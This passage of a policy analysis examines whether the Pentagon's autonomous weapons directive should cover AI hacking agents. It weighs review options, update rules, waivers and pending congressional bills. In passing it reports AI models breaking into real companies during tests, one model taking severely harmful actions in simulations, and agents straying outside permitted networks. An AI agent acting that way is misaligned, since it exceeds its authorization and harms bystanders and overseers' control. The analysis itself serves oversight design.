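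To explain the 2019 statement, Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had been autonomous and lethal enough to need review or the Deputy Secretary had waived the requirement. Some program managers may also have avoided autonomy because they wrongly thought the directive banned it.

The department has since stopped answering the question. In January 2023, officials told campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the department that year how it was carrying out the revised process, and reported in October that the department was not giving details. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. The defense committees may know more, because they are supposed to receive a yearly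 report on approvals.

The public therefore has no figures on how long a senior review takes or how often officials refuse approval. The best clue is a remark by Horowitz at a CSIS event in 2024, where he called getting several under secretaries and the Vice Chairman to approve a weapon twice "a huge bureaucratic lift." He meant to show that the department takes safety seriously, but the remark also suggests a procedure suited to a handful of weapons a year.

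### Why the procedure fits software badly

The first round of senior review comes before formal development. That timing makes sense for a missile, because the department is about to commit a lot of money to one design, but software development often has no equivalent point. Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a separate route for buying software, with a planning phase and an execution phase instead of the usual milestones. A cyber unit might not use a formal program. A few programmers can connect a commercial language model to existing hacking tools in days, so a working agent may exist before anyone asks for permission to develop it.

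Early research does not require senior approval, and this gap matters more for hacking agents than for missiles. An experimental missile normally stays on a test range, but the AI models that broke into real companies in 2026 did so during tests, a stage that senior review does not cover. A military agent could do the same before any of the three officials had heard of the agent.

Updates would be the hardest part of a hacking agent's review. *DoD Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in Weapon Systems")* requires a modified weapon to repeat both rounds of review, before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions or targets "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Engineers might go years without changing a missile's guidance software, but a hacking agent goes out of date whenever defenders patch a flaw or a developer releases a better model.

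The directive does not specify who decides whether a change is substantial. Presumably the military service that owns the weapon decides first, and it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice.

### A year of updates

Suppose the exclusion is gone and the three officials have approved an agent that chooses its own targets on enemy military networks. Over the next year, engineers replace its language model four times and update its hacking tools every week. In June, commanders decide to use it against electrical equipment as well as servers.

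On a strict reading, every new model or tool changes the agent's algorithms and requires a new review. On a loose reading, engineers can change the software freely as long as the agent still does what officials approved, so only the new type of target requires one. Officials could also take a middle position and review new models but not new tools.

| Reading | What needs a new review | New reviews | Rounds of approval | Signatures |
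|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 models, 52 tool updates, 1 new type of target | 57 | 114 | 342 |
| Middle | 4 models, 1 new type of target | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Loose | 1 new type of target | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Under the strict reading, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman would each sign more than twice a week for this one agent. Even if both rounds of review took only two weeks each, every tool would reach its users a month late. The actual number of signatures would be higher, because an agent can write new tools during an operation. If the strict reading were applied literally, the agent would have to stop inside the enemy's network each time it needed a new tool and wait for six signatures.

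The strict reading is also hard to defend from the text, because a small update to a scanning tool does not "substantially" change anything or take the agent outside its approval.

The loose reading is workable but could let a dangerous change through. For example, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's simulated exercises, but an engineer might have described replacing Opus 4.7 with Mythos 5 as a routine upgrade because the missions and targets were the same.

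The middle reading would catch it, but approval would be slow. If both rounds of review together took a month, officials would spend nearly a third of each model's three-month life deciding whether to allow it. If they took three months, each model would be out of date by the time it was approved.

Test results would be a better trigger for another review than the type of change. The officials could approve the agent for certain networks and targets and set a maximum rate at which it may stray outside them. A new model would need review and signatures only if it exceeded that rate in tests. The directive does not provide for such a limit, but officials could write one into the scope of their approval.

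To be 95% confident that an agent strays in fewer than 1% of missions, testers need about 300 runs without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Testers can run many copies at once, so 300 runs of 20 hours might take only a day or two. The results are useful only if the simulated network is enough like a real one.

Weekly tool updates would still need the directive's ordinary tests even when they did not need senior review. Automated tests could probably run weekly, but tests that need a team of human defenders could not.

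### The urgent-need waiver

The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need," so the procedure would not have to block an important operation. If a war began the week after a model change, a waiver could let commanders use the new version without waiting for the two rounds of review.

The drawback is that the check disappears when a mistake could do the most damage. An agent that enters a neutral country's network is more dangerous during a war or crisis than at a calmer time. Almost any cyber operation can also look urgent, because an enemy may at any time patch the flaw it depends on. If officials adopted the strict reading, units would probably ask for waivers routinely, and the Deputy Secretary would in practice become the reviewer.

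*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly defense authorization acts, explains that Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress. Within 30 days of a waiver, the Pentagon must send the defense committees an unclassified notice that identifies the weapon, gives the reason for the waiver and estimates how long it will last. The Pentagon can put other details in a classified annex.

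Even a vague unclassified notice might reveal too much about a cyber tool, so most of the detail would probably go in the annex. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon does not have to tell the committees when a waiver lasts longer than expected, and they suggest that Congress require updates. None of this currently applies to hacking agents, because they fall outside the directive and so never need a waiver.

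### Six options compared

The delays in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has published review times.

| Option | What it would catch | What it would miss | Who would decide | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the exclusion | Only what legal reviews and approvals of operations already catch | Faults that become clear only over many missions | Service lawyers and the officials who approve operations | None |
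| Delete the exclusion | Destructive agents that choose their own targets, and poorly tested cyberweapons in general | Spying agents; senior officials would also not see agents with operator-selected targets | The owning service, then three senior officials | Probably months for a first approval, then anything from none to constant delay |
| Include tools above a threshold of harm | Agents that could foreseeably kill people or wreck equipment | Agents built for minor effects that stray into something important | Whoever applies the threshold, then one or more senior officials | Months for a few tools, none for the rest |
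| Write a separate directive | Whatever its drafters choose, which could include spying agents | Everything until the department finishes it | Possibly Cyber Command and civilian cyber officials | Perhaps years to write, then less for each tool |
| Test autonomy when approving operations | An agent that is wrong for a particular mission, including spying missions | Accidents during testing, and small risks that add up | A commander, the Secretary or the president | Hours or days if test results are ready, weeks if not |
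| Require reports to Congress | Patterns of failure after they happen | The first accident, and anything nobody notices | The Pentagon, with Congress able to respond later | None before use |

### Keeping the exclusion

The argument for leaving the exclusion alone is strongest if the secret rules for approving operations already require good test results. Leaving it alone also suits the department's current priorities. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official who accepts that judgment has little reason to add a review.

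Trump's order for an update also requires the department to review the directive every year. If officials keep the exclusion now, they could reconsider it after a serious accident or a year of test results.

A general check on Pentagon AI might eventually fill part of the gap. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a team of technology officials to create, by June 2027, a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The method must cover testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028.

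An AI hacking agent could easily fall outside this check because the act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The military's most dangerous agent might have only a few dozen specialist users. The act also excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn about small user groups in general but do not discuss hacking agents.

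### Deleting the exclusion, and new definitions

An amendment deleting the cyberspace exclusion would be simple to draft, but it would apply the directive's testing and design requirements to many ordinary cyberweapons while sending only some AI hacking agents to senior review. Two 2026 proposals would change the directive's definitions, but neither deals with cyber tools.

In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". The case for this definition comes mainly from Ukraine, where drones conduct about 80% of strike missions and software increasingly coordinates them. If a program assigns a hundred drones to a hundred targets, reviewing only the drones would miss the most important decision, which is the assignment itself.

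Their definition does not fit an AI hacking agent well, because such an agent is neither inside a munition nor in command of one. Elsewhere they say the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to "a kill or to destruction," which would include a hacking agent that wrecks a turbine. But they don't mention the directive's exclusion of cyberspace capabilities. If it stayed in place, hacking agents would remain exempt however broadly the directive defined a weapon.

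Their proposal would affect software that coordinates several kinds of weapon, which they expect will eventually choose between "kinetic and non-kinetic" means of attack. If that software could choose to bomb a radar site or hack it, the new definition would cover the software but still exclude a separate agent that carried out the hack.

In his Just Security article, Noah Tan argues that the directive needs clearer definitions rather than an overhaul. He asks the Pentagon to explain how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and to decide where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions fit among the directive's categories. He has planning assistants for commanders in mind and does not discuss cyberspace capabilities.

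Still, if the department deleted the exclusion, both clarifications would help it distinguish an agent that follows an operator's target list from one that chooses its own targets.

A bill in the U.S. Congress would widen the definition in another way, by counting a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without a person. Very few hacking agents would remain semi-autonomous under this wording, because the "or" could make a cyber tool autonomous as soon as it scanned a network and recognized possible targets, even if an operator then chose which one to attack.

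### A threshold for serious harm

The proposal closest to a middle course is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June. It would write a review of autonomous weapons into law. Its list of exceptions largely follows the directive's, but the bill excludes cyberspace capabilities only if they are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature."

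The exclusion would probably no longer cover an agent designed to black out a city, since power cuts can kill, but it would probably still cover one designed to erase a military radar server, even if that agent chose which other machines to disable along the way. This approach would spare most cyber units any extra work. It would also leave out many of the agents whose mistakes could cause a diplomatic crisis, because an agent can enter a neutral government's network without killing anyone.

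Lethality is hard to judge for a tool with many uses. An operator can tell the same agent to freeze a radar screen or to shut down a hospital's power. Officials who consider only what its makers intend will miss the accidents that a review should prevent, but if they consider every unintended action it might take, almost any agent with internet access could be lethal.

A workable compromise would be to judge lethality by what the agent could reach if it ignored its instructions. Officials could reasonably call it non-lethal if network controls confined it to an enemy's military computers, but not if it could move freely across the internet. This test would give developers a reason to build in technical limits. The bill does not include such a test or specify who would judge lethality.

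The scope of the bill's exception is also somewhat unclear. The bill requires reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapon systems, but introduces the exceptions as categories of autonomous weapon systems. A lawyer could argue that a spying agent is an AI capability and not a weapon, so the exception doesn't apply and the agent needs review. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since another exception covers autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

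For covered tools, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would sign alone in the first round of review, and in the second would only have to consult the Vice Chairman. This would be faster than today's review, which needs three signatures. But this under secretary's job includes promoting new technology, and the Under Secretary for Policy, who is better placed to think about other countries' reactions, would no longer have a veto.

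The first round of review would also come earlier, before prototyping. That would help prevent accidents in testing, because someone would have to examine the plans before a dangerous agent ran. But it would be awkward for software, since programmers often need to build a prototype to find out what they are proposing.

Updates would be much easier because an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant." If an agent changed as often as the imaginary one above, one approval could cover twelve model changes and 156 tool updates. But if officials treated every new model as similar, an agent that followed instructions much less reliably could operate for years under an earlier version's approval. The bill partly guards against this by requiring continued monitoring and new tests after changes.

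The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that covered systems work as intended against realistic opponents, regardless of how the department bought them. This requirement would include cheap software, which the independent testers can currently ignore. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office could struggle to test more kinds of weapons with far less money.

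Congress could instead set the threshold at physical damage, which would be easier to judge than lethality and would cover an agent that wrecks an unattended generator. A test like the "significant consequences" standard in Obama's 2012 order would also cover intrusions that risk serious retaliation without killing anyone. Planners already estimate such risks for individual operations, but they would have to learn to estimate them for a reusable tool before knowing its missions.

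### A separate directive for cyber autonomy

A separate directive could use terms that suit networks. It could limit an agent to approved network addresses instead of a geographic area, require tests on networks that include bystanders' computers, and allow routine updates as long as test results stayed within agreed limits. It could also cover spying agents, which can enter the wrong country's systems as easily as destructive ones.

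A separate directive could assign the review to officials who know the subject, such as the commander of Cyber Command and the civilian head of cyber policy, and require consultation with the State Department. Too many reviewers would bring back the delays the directive was supposed to avoid, but if Cyber Command were the only reviewer, it would be judging its own tools.

The main problem with such a policy is getting it written, because the bureaucratic obstacles that the 2012 drafters feared probably remain. Drafters would now have more to work with, including test results from commercial models and over ten years of experience with the original directive. But writing the policy could still take years, during which AI hacking agents would remain outside the rules.

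The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in section 1535 of the 2026 act, could start work on a review. The committee must propose policies for evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, and report by January 31, 2027. Its leaders are the Deputy Secretary, who signs directives like 3000.09, and the Vice Chairman, who takes part in the directive's senior review.

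However, the committee has no budget or staff of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed as of the end of June 2026. Its instructions cover AI agents and call for safeguards to maintain human decision-making, but they do not mention autonomous cyber tools by name.

### Testing autonomy before each operation

The president, the Secretary or a commander already approves cyber operations, so the department could add questions about autonomy to that process without creating a new board. The planners might have to answer the following:

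- When did testers last examine this exact version of the agent, and how often did it leave its permitted networks?
- Which addresses can it reach if it ignores its instructions?
- What does it do when its target disappears or it loses contact with its operators?
- Which steps need a person's approval, and how quickly can that person stop it?

This would catch problems that a general review might miss. For example, an agent that works well on a small military network might be a poor choice for a commercial data center full of civilian systems. The approving official could also require software to repeat the limits before every risky action, as Anthropic's tests suggest. The questions would also apply to spying missions and to attacks on targets that an operator had selected.

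Without a common record, each official sees only one mission at a time. Officials who need an operation tomorrow will also be tempted to accept poor test results, while those who review a tool months earlier can more easily send it back.

How long a review would delay an operation depends on who does the testing and when. Answering the questions might take an afternoon if a central office has already tested the current version, but the operation could wait for weeks if each unit has to arrange its own tests. The public would probably not learn whether the department had added any part of such a review.

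### Reports to Congress

Congress could require the Pentagon to report more without changing the approval process. The Pentagon does not have to identify which cyber tools choose their own targets in the reports it already sends Congress. An amendment could require it to do so, and to report how many times an agent left its permitted networks and whether anyone outside the military noticed.

Near misses would be especially useful to review. If an agent strayed into contractors' computers ten times without doing harm, that would be good evidence that it will eventually harm someone. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository might or might not include cases involving hacking agents, depending on which systems the final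 law covers.

The committee based its draft largely on the Coons–Reed bill and took other parts from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's account does not mention cyber tools, so it does not show whether the committee kept the exclusion for non-lethal ones. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Senate draft does not address the directive's urgent-need waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

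The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and require procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and stops the use of force by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. That wording might be broad enough to cover a destructive hacking agent. But the provision specifies what the new policy must contain, and Basumallik and colleagues describe nothing in it that would remove the cyber exclusion.

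Reports arrive after the military has used a tool, they depend on somebody noticing the failure, and a classified report may reach only a few members of Congress and their staff. But they impose little burden, and they would give Congress the evidence to decide whether a stricter rule is worthwhile. If legislators write detailed rules, Basumallik and colleagues suggest making them expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to check whether they still fit the technology.

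The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) stalled on July 14, when a motion to take it up received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing a bill passed by the full House with a Senate committee's draft. Congress had enacted neither version by early December.
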